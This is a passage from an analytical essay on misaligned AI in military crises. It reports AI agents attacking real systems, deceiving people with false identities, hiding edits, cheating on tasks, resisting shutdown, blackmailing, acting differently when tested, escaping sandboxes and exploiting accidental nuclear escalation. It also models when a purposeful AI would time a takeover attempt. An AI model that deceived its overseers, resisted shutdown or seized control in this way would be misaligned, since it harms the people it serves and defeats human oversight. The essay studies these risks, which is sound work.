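The researchers then reran the model from points in the transcript, changing what it saw. When it was about to commit to the malicious package, stronger signs of a real network made it more likely to say the target might be real (about 88% of runs, up from 11%). It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same share as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from taking its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

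A recent reminder of the task's limits had a more encouraging effect. With no reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns. An agent that wanted to spread malicious software for its own ends would have had little reason to stop when reminded. It seems more likely that the model's recent work influenced it more than an instruction it had read earlier.

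The behaviour of two of the other models supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment in any of the incidents.

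The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, did find concealment. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access. In ten runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, or 21% of the 43 runs that used it. The tenth was one of 35 runs that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 3%.

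In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. When somebody questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

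AISI concluded that the agents did all this to complete the challenge, although many people would expect deception and cooperation between agents from a system with plans of its own. Some had wrongly inferred from a faulty prompt that no permitted solution existed, but others misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI's later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), suggests that ignorance of the harm is a poor explanation for such behaviour. In simulated replications, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

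Newer models appear to be less reckless. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic still considers the newer models' rates concerning.

AI agents are also careless outside cybersecurity. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was told to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates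 of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% on the same test, so scores can differ almost eightfold even between models from one developer. This suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a company builds and trains each model. Even low rates add up for an agent that works all day. If each task carried an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 tasks would be 55%.

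In AISI's tests from July, all five models cheated without being prompted to. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed cases. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Unlike a sensor fault, some of this behavior was purposeful, such as spending a day and a half looking for another way in. In a crisis, a system this persistent could do much of what Panda fears, including breaking into networks and deceiving people, while pursuing a goal that its own government had set. The difference is that the danger would depend on the assigned task. If the government withdrew or changed that task, the system should no longer have a reason to do harm, provided that it stopped when told.

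### Resistance to shutdown

An AI system's refusal to stop is weaker evidence of an independent aim than it seems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, most of them standard in rational choice theory, an agent that expects a better outcome if nobody switches it off will reliably try to prevent anyone from doing so. The theorem does not depend on what the agent values, so an agent that cared only about the job its operators gave it would meet the condition whenever the job was unfinished.

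Thorstad doubts that the argument applies to catastrophes. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them. A nuclear war, for example, would leave the submarine tracker with nothing to track. But these goals would restrain the system only if it connected its refusal to the danger of war, and Mythos 5 was not good at drawing unwelcome conclusions about its own actions.

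In one of the 2025 experiments that drew attention to the subject, Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to shut the models down and was having an affair. Leading models regularly tried to blackmail the executive. Critics called the scenario contrived, and the researchers accepted that a real deployment was unlikely to present so many cues at once.

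Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues used a more mundane set-up, which Thorstad examines in detail. Thirteen models worked through a list of math problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction to comply took priority over all others.

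Google DeepMind researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda reran the experiment with three leading models in 2025. Resistance disappeared once the instructions explained that complying meant going on to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they had to stop because their operators meant to wipe them and install a more capable system. If the models had a drive to survive, that news would be expected to make them resist harder.

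Confusion does not fully explain the resistance, though. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, notes that Schlatter's models resisted more often when the shutdown instruction moved from the user's message to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which models are supposed to give more weight. The study also cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the least frequent motives for misconduct, at roughly 16%, but the rate in real use is unknown.

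In October, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger test, reported in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a way to check a signature proving that the request came from the authorised operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest failure rate for any model was 11.7%.

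The researchers also tried the requests without a signature check and planted false stop requests in files the models read as part of their work. The table gives the results for the set of tasks with the highest overall rate.

| Model | Ignored a stop request, signature check available | Ignored a stop request, no signature check | Obeyed a false request planted in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
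| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

AI systems that seem to defy an order are therefore often unsure who gave it. When requests were unsigned, the models that best resisted false ones also tended to ignore more real ones. This problem would be worse for an armed force, because an enemy would have a strong reason to forge an order to stand down.

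Doubt does not explain all the failures either. In the sessions from real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. When models gave a reason, it was often that the task came first or was nearly done. Biyani and colleagues do not list a wish to keep running for its own sake as a separate reason, although an "other" category covers 8% to 17% of failures. A model's explanation may also differ from the actual cause of its behaviour, and about half the failures on one set of tasks came with no explanation.

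An office could tolerate failure rates of a few percent, but they would matter much more to a government deciding whether to make a concession in return for a rival's promise to stand its systems down.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In 96% of runs in a pre-release trial by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings.

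That makes a low rate of misconduct in a test hard to interpret. Suppose a model suspected a test in 96% of runs and behaved perfectly in all of them. An overall misconduct rate of 3% would then mean misconduct in 75% of the other runs. This assumption is extreme, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it, but an overall rate cannot rule it out.

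Anthropic has examined its models' internal activity for signs that awareness of a test shaped their behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that such awareness shaped behaviour in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, and criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much behaviour changed or in which direction. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise tests (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

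Suspecting that a setting is simulated can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. In Anthropic's replica of the incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have held back on a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation.

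### Why military use could make matters worse

Most of these tests involved office work, programming or computer security exercises. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, expects misalignment to be more likely and harder to notice in military use, according to its working paper *Off Target* (March 2026).

Part of the reason is that developers now train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including shortcuts the developers did not foresee. The paper's example of a simpler failure is an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to go right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. CNAS suggests that a military system might similarly learn to win engagements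 without regard for escalation, and that nobody would notice until a situation arose in which winning and avoiding escalation required different actions.

Wars and crises are full of such situations, because they differ from peacetime training and an enemy tries to make them differ more. The usual training in honesty and harmlessness also suits military work badly, since armed forces need systems that keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help use force. Developers would have to teach a model to do these things only when authorised. CNAS adds that stories about military AI turning on its operators are common in the text models learn from, and may influence how a model behaves in a military role.

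A system with the wrong objective can pass its tests because that objective happens to produce the right behaviour in them. Anthropic researchers have deliberately built models whose harmful behaviour appeared only after a particular trigger, and the behaviour survived safety training. Buyers can also make such problems harder to detect. If a defence ministry rejected every model whose written reasoning showed signs of misconduct, developers might train models to stop showing those signs without stopping the misconduct itself.

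The argument is plausible but mostly inferred from civilian models. CNAS acknowledges that researchers have done little work on whether military settings change a model's tendency to misbehave. Its paper predates the summer's incidents, which support the argument in one respect, because the models behaved worst in exercises where their task was to attack something.

### What would show a stable aim

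The evidence shows beyond reasonable doubt that several companies' models have acted carelessly, including on real networks. It also shows that models sometimes fail to stop when an authorised operator tells them to, though usually at low rates when the order is clear and they can verify it. It does not show that any widely used model has a stable aim of its own. In every incident that Anthropic and AISI investigated, the misconduct served the task the testers had set.

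This absence is less reassuring because such an aim may be hard to see. AISI also told models to escape from a weak simulated sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. Because the models were told to escape, the experiment measures their skill at escaping, not their inclination to try. But a model with that skill and an aim worth hiding might leave little trace in the kind of record investigators have been searching. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

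In the coin experiment, researchers discovered what the agent had learned by separating two goals that had always coincided. Testers could do something similar by giving a model many unrelated jobs, each with an opportunity to gain something of general use, such as extra computing power. The gain would help with the work in half the jobs and hinder it in the other half. A careless model might take the opportunity in 20% of the jobs where it helped and in almost none of the others. If a model took the opportunity equally often in both halves, carelessness would not explain its behaviour.

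One such result could still be a quirk of the test. The case for a stable aim would be strong if the model sought the same thing across different jobs, kept seeking it after clear orders not to, and found new routes when operators blocked the old ones. It would be stronger still if the evidence came from ordinary use, with no signs of a test, and if investigators could name the aim in advance and predict what the model would do next. A simulated crisis could also distinguish the model's own goal from its government's, if the move that best served the government required giving up something the model had sought in its other work.

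## Would an AI use a crisis as an opportunity?

The Manchurian plotters had an aim their government did not share, and they had to choose when to act on it. An AI system with an aim of its own would face the same choice. No widely used model is known to have such an aim, so predictions of when one would act have to rest on assumptions, with some help from simulated crises.

### Acting now or waiting

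Suppose a system could try to take something its operators would refuse it, such as lasting control of a command network. Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds, G what the system gains if it does, C what it loses if it fails, and V the value of waiting. A purposeful system acts when

pG - (1 - p)C > V.

Suppose G = 100, C = 50, and an attempt has a 20% chance of success in quiet times, 40% in a mild crisis and 60% in a severe one. The expected value of acting is then -20 in quiet times, 10 in a mild crisis and 40 in a severe one.

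V, the value of waiting, depends on what the system expects to happen if it holds back. Suppose severe crises come once in ten years on average, and the operators will replace the system after five years on average. The chance that a severe crisis comes before the replacement is one in three, which makes V about 13. Acting in a mild crisis is worth only 10, so the system lets mild crises pass and acts in a severe one. If the operators will replace it after two years on average, the chance falls to one in six and V to about 7, so the system acts in a mild crisis too. A government that announces the early replacement of a suspect system could therefore bring forward the attempt it fears.

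*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly compares continuing to operate with accepting interruption, including the downsides of each. Continuing is not always better, since the task may be finished or another system may be able to take it over. If a system prefers to continue but has no action that could affect the interruption, its p is zero and it never acts.

Experiments have barely tested whether AI systems would wait for an opportunity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation, both of which presented models with an acute threat and recorded their reaction. Neither tested for concealed abilities, resource gathering or preventive action over a long period, so a system that was waiting for an opportunity might have passed both.

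### What a crisis changes

A crisis can raise p by expanding a system's permissions. Governments that fear an attack on their headquarters delegate authority in advance, and the same fear might lead them to let software reroute messages or reassign sensors without human approval. Officials also have less time to investigate anything odd. Slovic and Lin expect AI to flood leaders with information in a crisis, and an officer with too many reports to read is less likely to notice a false one.

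A failed attempt may also be less risky for the AI during a crisis, because the enemy is the obvious suspect. In peacetime, if somebody catches a forged order, the inquiry that follows may trace it to the AI.

But a crisis could also make an attempt harder. Forces on alert put more people on watch, cut connections to outside networks, and question unusual orders. If these precautions outweighed the extra authority, the system would do better to act outside a crisis.

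If a crisis does help an AI, the best time for it to act is probably near the crisis's worst point, because delegation and distraction both tend to grow with the danger. A state that judges a crisis by its early weeks would get no warning of this risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival's forces include a system that waits for a severe crisis, and an even chance that its attempt would end in war. The week in which the crisis becomes severe then carries an extra 5% risk of war, equal to the total risk that the less resolute state in the earlier example would accept.

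### Why it might leave a crisis alone

A nuclear war could destroy the power stations, chip factories and repair crews an AI system depends on. Before counting this loss, acting in a severe crisis is better than waiting by about 27 in the example. If the loss is set at 500, the system waits when it thinks its attempt would raise the chance of nuclear war by more than about 5 percentage points. This reason to wait lasts only while the system needs human industry.

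An AI system could also intervene in a crisis because it depends on people. If it expected two governments to blunder into a war that would destroy its electricity supply, it might take over their communications to stop them. It would be acting without either government's authorisation, though both might be glad of it afterwards.

### Threats and bargains

Threats cannot deter a random accident. In the opening chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observes that they also often fail to control madmen and small children, because a threat depends on the rationality of its target. A purposeful AI should be easier to deter than either. Suppose its operators raised the penalty for failure from 50 to 150 by arranging to shut down every copy of a system that made an attempt. Acting in a severe crisis would then be worth nothing, and the system would never act.

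The operators would have to catch it, though. If they traced only half of failed attempts, and the system lost nothing from an untraced failure, its expected loss from failure would be 75. Acting in a severe crisis would then be worth 30, so the system would act.

Schelling also warns that an enemy without a tolerable way out may react like a trapped lion. If operators mean to delete a system however it behaves, the threat of deletion gives it no reason to behave well. Schelling adds that threatening all-out retaliation encourages an enemy who has decided to disobey to start with an all-out strike. By the same logic, if operators would delete a system for even a small unauthorised act, a system that had decided to act would do best to start with its largest act.

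Bargaining offers the system something in return for restraint. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law, people and advanced AI systems are probably caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by permanently disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict greatly harms both. To illustrate, suppose each side gets 3 if both hold off and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3.

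Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems some of the private-law rights that companies already have, such as the right to make contracts and hold property. They think a right not to suffer needless harm would achieve little on its own. With contracts and property, each side would have something to lose by attacking. If trade added 3 to what each side gets when both hold off, peace would be worth 6 to each, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack, because it would get 1 instead of 0. So holding off is the better choice only for a side that is more than 50% confident that the other will hold off too.

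That confidence would be hard to sustain in a crisis. Governments facing war take emergency powers, seize property and suspend contracts, and an AI system could expect the same treatment. The government would also have to trust a system it had reason to suspect. A bargain both sides had kept for years might survive a crisis better than one offered during it.

### What quiet crises teach

A government whose AI systems have caused no trouble in several crises may conclude that they are safe, but whether it is right depends on the kind of danger it had in mind.

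Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that a system has a hidden fault that would cause disaster in 5% of crises. Such a fault has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of staying quiet through ten crises. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the fault exists then falls to

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) ≈ 6%.

An AI that acts only in a severe crisis can be given the same 10% probability. That probability would stay at 10% after ten mild crises, or a hundred, because they would pass quietly whether or not such an AI existed.

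If the government initially gives the fault and the patient AI a 10% probability each, and assumes that at most one is present, the ten quiet crises lower the probability of the fault to 6.2% and raise that of the AI to 10.4%. The AI becomes more likely because the quiet record is evidence against only the fault.

Schelling remarked that surviving a round of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. His remark applies to a player who knows the gun is loaded. A player who was unsure would learn something from each round he survived. If he thought there was a 10% chance that a six-chamber revolver held one bullet, and spun the cylinder before every pull, ten harmless pulls would lower his estimate to about 2%. Every pull is an equally good test because a loaded revolver is equally likely to fire in any round.

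A severe crisis would be a better test for a patient AI. If such an AI would act in half of all severe crises, a single quiet one would cut the probability that there is such an AI from 10% to about 5%. But severe crises are rare, and very few have happened since capable AI was developed. In the meantime, after a run of quiet mild crises, a government may give its AI systems more authority, which makes an attempt more likely to succeed in the next severe one.

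### Payne's simulated crises

Simulations can put AI models into severe crises as often as researchers like. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Their makers have since released more capable models. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. In total, the games lasted 329 turns and produced about 780,000 words of written reasoning.

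Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 options, described only in words, ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory.

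The program also created random accidents. When a model chose an action at or above nuclear signalling, the program had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. Only the model whose action had changed learned that it was an accident, while its opponent saw just the resulting action.

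The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95% of the games. The first column may include some games in which a model threatened to destroy cities but did not use a weapon, because that threat ranks above a limited strike on Payne's scale.

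Strategic nuclear war, the highest level, occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn of a scenario whose briefing warned that the enemy was about to launch and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below strategic war, and in the other a campaign of tactical strikes, three steps below. Its choices contributed to both wars, because an accident could raise the level by three steps at most.

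The models never used any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The most accommodating action they took was returning their forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. After one model took an action at the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The lack of concessions, which Payne finds alarming and which seems to suggest that an AI would be hard to deter, may reflect his game more than the models. His rules rewarded force, and several briefings included warnings that backing down would bring ruin, so a model playing to win had little reason to concede.

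GPT-5.2's results fit the formula for waiting fairly well. In games without a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it reached that level every time and won 75% of them. On the last turn of one game, when waiting no longer had any value, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and used a nuclear weapon. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

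The models also treated accidents as opportunities. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation was accidental, although they had been prompted to consider doing so. In a game against a copy of itself, Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and planned to "leverage this 'madman' perception" to hold on to its gains. GPT-5.2 also saw a "'madman' window" in one of its accidents, and Claude thought that one of its accidents might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

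In these cases the risk began as a random event, and a purposeful player then tried to exploit it. The opponents tended to mistake accidents for deliberate aggression, so an honest explanation might have calmed them if they had believed it.

### Whether other simulations agree

Payne's games followed two studies from 2024 of models that are now very old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run fictional countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation in that study, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). In the second study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security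 experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices.

More recent work suggests that a game's set-up matters a great deal. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a border dispute and let them set their own agendas. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and used freer rules than Payne, so they do not claim to know which difference mattered. Still, the result fits the suspicion that Payne's players escalated because the game gave them something to win.

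In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, for advice on single decisions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Most of these were threats, and no model recommended use more than 1.9% of the time. These rates are much lower than Payne's, probably in part because a single question has no opponent who keeps pushing and no score to win.

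Jensen and colleagues gave models each escalation prompt five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. A model pursuing a fixed aim of its own through these answers should have been more consistent, at least on questions where that aim was at stake. The inconsistency suggests that the choices depended partly on chance in how the models generate text.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested opportunism more directly. In the last round of a game, nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the country was already sure to win. GPT-5.2 and three other models recommended launching every time when the prompt was in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In terms of the formula, success was certain and failure carried no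 penalty, so if a model didn't recommend launching, its advice must have depended on something besides winning.

That weight was not very stable. A follow-up gave Sonnet the same English prompt but told it which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. A government that tested an AI adviser in one language might therefore learn little about its advice in another.

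### Opportunism and disloyalty

In all these studies, the models played or advised leaders, and they pursued either assigned goals or those of the state they represented. Gemini planned to exploit its accident for the country it was leading. The games therefore show that models can recognise and use an opportunity, as a disloyal system would need to do, but not that a model would use one against the state it served.

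According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An AI with its own aims would therefore more likely be an adviser or a communications manager than make those decisions itself, and it would have to work through officials who could refuse.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* mentions simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. This disobedience is closer to disloyalty than anything in Payne's games. But a model might disobey just to finish its assigned mission, as the models in the cybersecurity incidents did.

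In an informal experiment from November, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) gave models a personal stake in a crisis. In the scenario, an AI called ARGUS managed its government's response to a minor naval incident without casualties. ARGUS could de-escalate with a diplomatic protest, or escalate with sanctions and mobilisation, which raised the risk of war to 10%. All five models de-escalated every time.

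Fitoussi then added that parliament would permanently shut ARGUS down that night and replace it with equally competent human diplomats if it de-escalated again. Four models still de-escalated, except in 2 of Kimi's 120 cases. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 cases, and continued to do so when escalation carried a 60% risk of war. Survival appeared as a motive in 93% of its private reasoning, while its public explanation was that the crisis needed AI oversight.

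We would expect this behaviour from a system that put its own continuation above its country's safety. The vote in the story also discouraged the system from showing restraint by threatening to punish it for doing so. To replace such a system safely, a government would have to replace it regardless of what it did in the crisis, or reward it for de-escalating.

The experiment is still weak evidence of a stable aim. It offered only two choices, and one prominent sentence tied the peaceful choice to shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* criticises an earlier shutdown study for a similar design, in which a model could preserve its goal only by acting harmfully. Such a test may measure how models solve the puzzle in front of them. In Schlatter's tests, the wording of the instructions also greatly affected Grok 4's resistance.

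Models may also behave differently when they treat a scenario as unreal. Touchent presented his question as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear use. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a similar effect when testers asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. Most models complied from the start, and the rest did so once the testers led them to treat the task as a game.

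Models could therefore look more willing to use nuclear weapons in simulated crises than they would be in real ones. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, accepts that war games can expose failures as stress tests, but argues that they cannot show that a system is safe to use. A system might also mistake a real crisis for a game, as Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation.

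## Does backing down still buy safety, and for which side?

A government that backs down in a nuclear crisis loses territory, influence or face, but gains safety. An AI system with its own aims might prolong the danger after the concession, so the government would lose just as much but gain less safety. If it gained much less, a shared risk of war might no longer force anyone to back down.

### The risk that quitting removes

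Powell's model leaves out residual risk, the risk of disaster that remains after a side has backed down, but his payoffs are enough to add it. As before, prevailing is worth W, quitting Q and disaster -D. Let r' be the total risk if the state stays until it prevails, and r the residual risk if it quits. Staying is worth (1 - r')W - r'D. Quitting is no longer worth Q for certain, but (1 - r)Q - rD. The state therefore quits only if

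(1 - r)Q - rD > (1 - r')W - r'D.

Collecting terms and dividing by W + D gives

(r' - r) / (1 - r) > R,

where R is again the state's resolve. The left-hand side is the risk that quitting removes. Dividing by 1 - r allows for the fact that disaster can happen only once, so staying adds danger only in the cases where quitting would have been safe. When r is zero, the condition shrinks to r' > R, the rule for an ordinary crisis.

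Suppose the state with a resolve of 5% faces a rival that will hold out for ten weeks at a risk of 1% a week. The total risk of outlasting the rival is 9.6%. If quitting ends the danger, it removes all 9.6%, and the state quits. If some of the danger instead comes from an AI system in the rival's forces that may carry on even if the state quits, so that r is 6%, quitting removes only 3.8%, and the state stays. The total risk of outlasting the rival is still 9.6%, so the crisis is no safer. With the earlier payoffs, staying is worth about -13 in both cases, but the value of quitting falls from -2 to about -15.7.

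The state will put up with about five weeks of danger to win. Suppose the rival's engineers need six more weeks to get the system under control, whatever the governments decide. Quitting then spares the state only four of the ten weeks of danger, too few to make it give up the prize.

The result changes if the engineers can start work only when the crisis is over. The danger then lasts six weeks beyond the end of the crisis, whoever wins, so the state faces sixteen weeks of danger if it stays and six if it quits. The total risk of staying rises to about 15%. But quitting still spares the state ten weeks of danger, so it quits, just as it would if the AI had obeyed. The rival has made the crisis much more dangerous for both sides without gaining leverage, because leverage depends only on the risk that quitting removes.

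The target acts on its own estimate of r, which may be wrong. If it wrongly expects the AI to carry on after a concession, it stays in a crisis it could safely have left. If it wrongly expects the AI to stop, it concedes and discovers the mistake afterwards. The threat has then worked once, but other governments will have seen that conceding did not make the target safe.

### What a target has to believe

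One of Schelling's examples shows why compliance has to end the danger quickly. A hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Both are in danger, whatever they do, until the hitchhiker has understood and obeyed and the driver has slowed down. The driver can accept this danger because it is brief. If the accelerator were stuck, throwing the gun away would not make the hitchhiker safer.

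Assurance is awkward to give because the coercer has to convince the target of its threat and its promise at the same time. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* points out that the coercer does mean to threaten and is not pretending to be harmless.

Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that threats fail so often partly because the states making them neglect the promise. American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how one counts, although few targets can have doubted American power. His evidence comes mainly from attempts to stop states acquiring nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, for example, Saddam Hussein came to think that sanctions on Iraq would continue whether or not he admitted weapons inspectors. In the formula, r had risen to equal r', and he stopped making concessions.

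Iran is a closer parallel to the AI case because part of the danger came from a country the main coercer, the United States, did not control. Israel might have bombed Iran's nuclear sites whatever Washington agreed to. Pauly finds that Tehran began negotiating only after the threat of an Israeli strike had receded. If threats alone moved governments, Iran should have been more willing to talk when that threat was greatest. But new leaders had also taken office in both Washington and Tehran, and the deal offered Iran large rewards, so the case does not isolate the effect of assurance.

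Software has already delivered threats without assurance that complying would end the harm. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, recounts the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which criminals linked to North Korea encrypted files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. The threat was credible because the harm had already happened, but victims had no good reason to think that paying would bring their files back. After a week, only about 300 had paid. Many of the others probably had copies or could do without the files, so distrust was not the only reason so few paid.

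An experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) separates the threat from the promise more cleanly. In March 2018, the researchers asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. They randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed for more. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable and the promise less so, while a record of restraint made the promise more believable. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both. They were ordinary citizens, who may think less than officials do about what happens after a concession.

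Nuclear strategists had reason to pay little attention to assurance. Cebul and colleagues point out that when two superpowers could destroy each other, each could assume the other would hold back once it had what it wanted. Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus likewise argue, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, that threats are widely useful while assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. A government that has just won a crisis has strong reasons not to start a nuclear war, but a misaligned AI might not share them.

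### A promise the owner cannot keep

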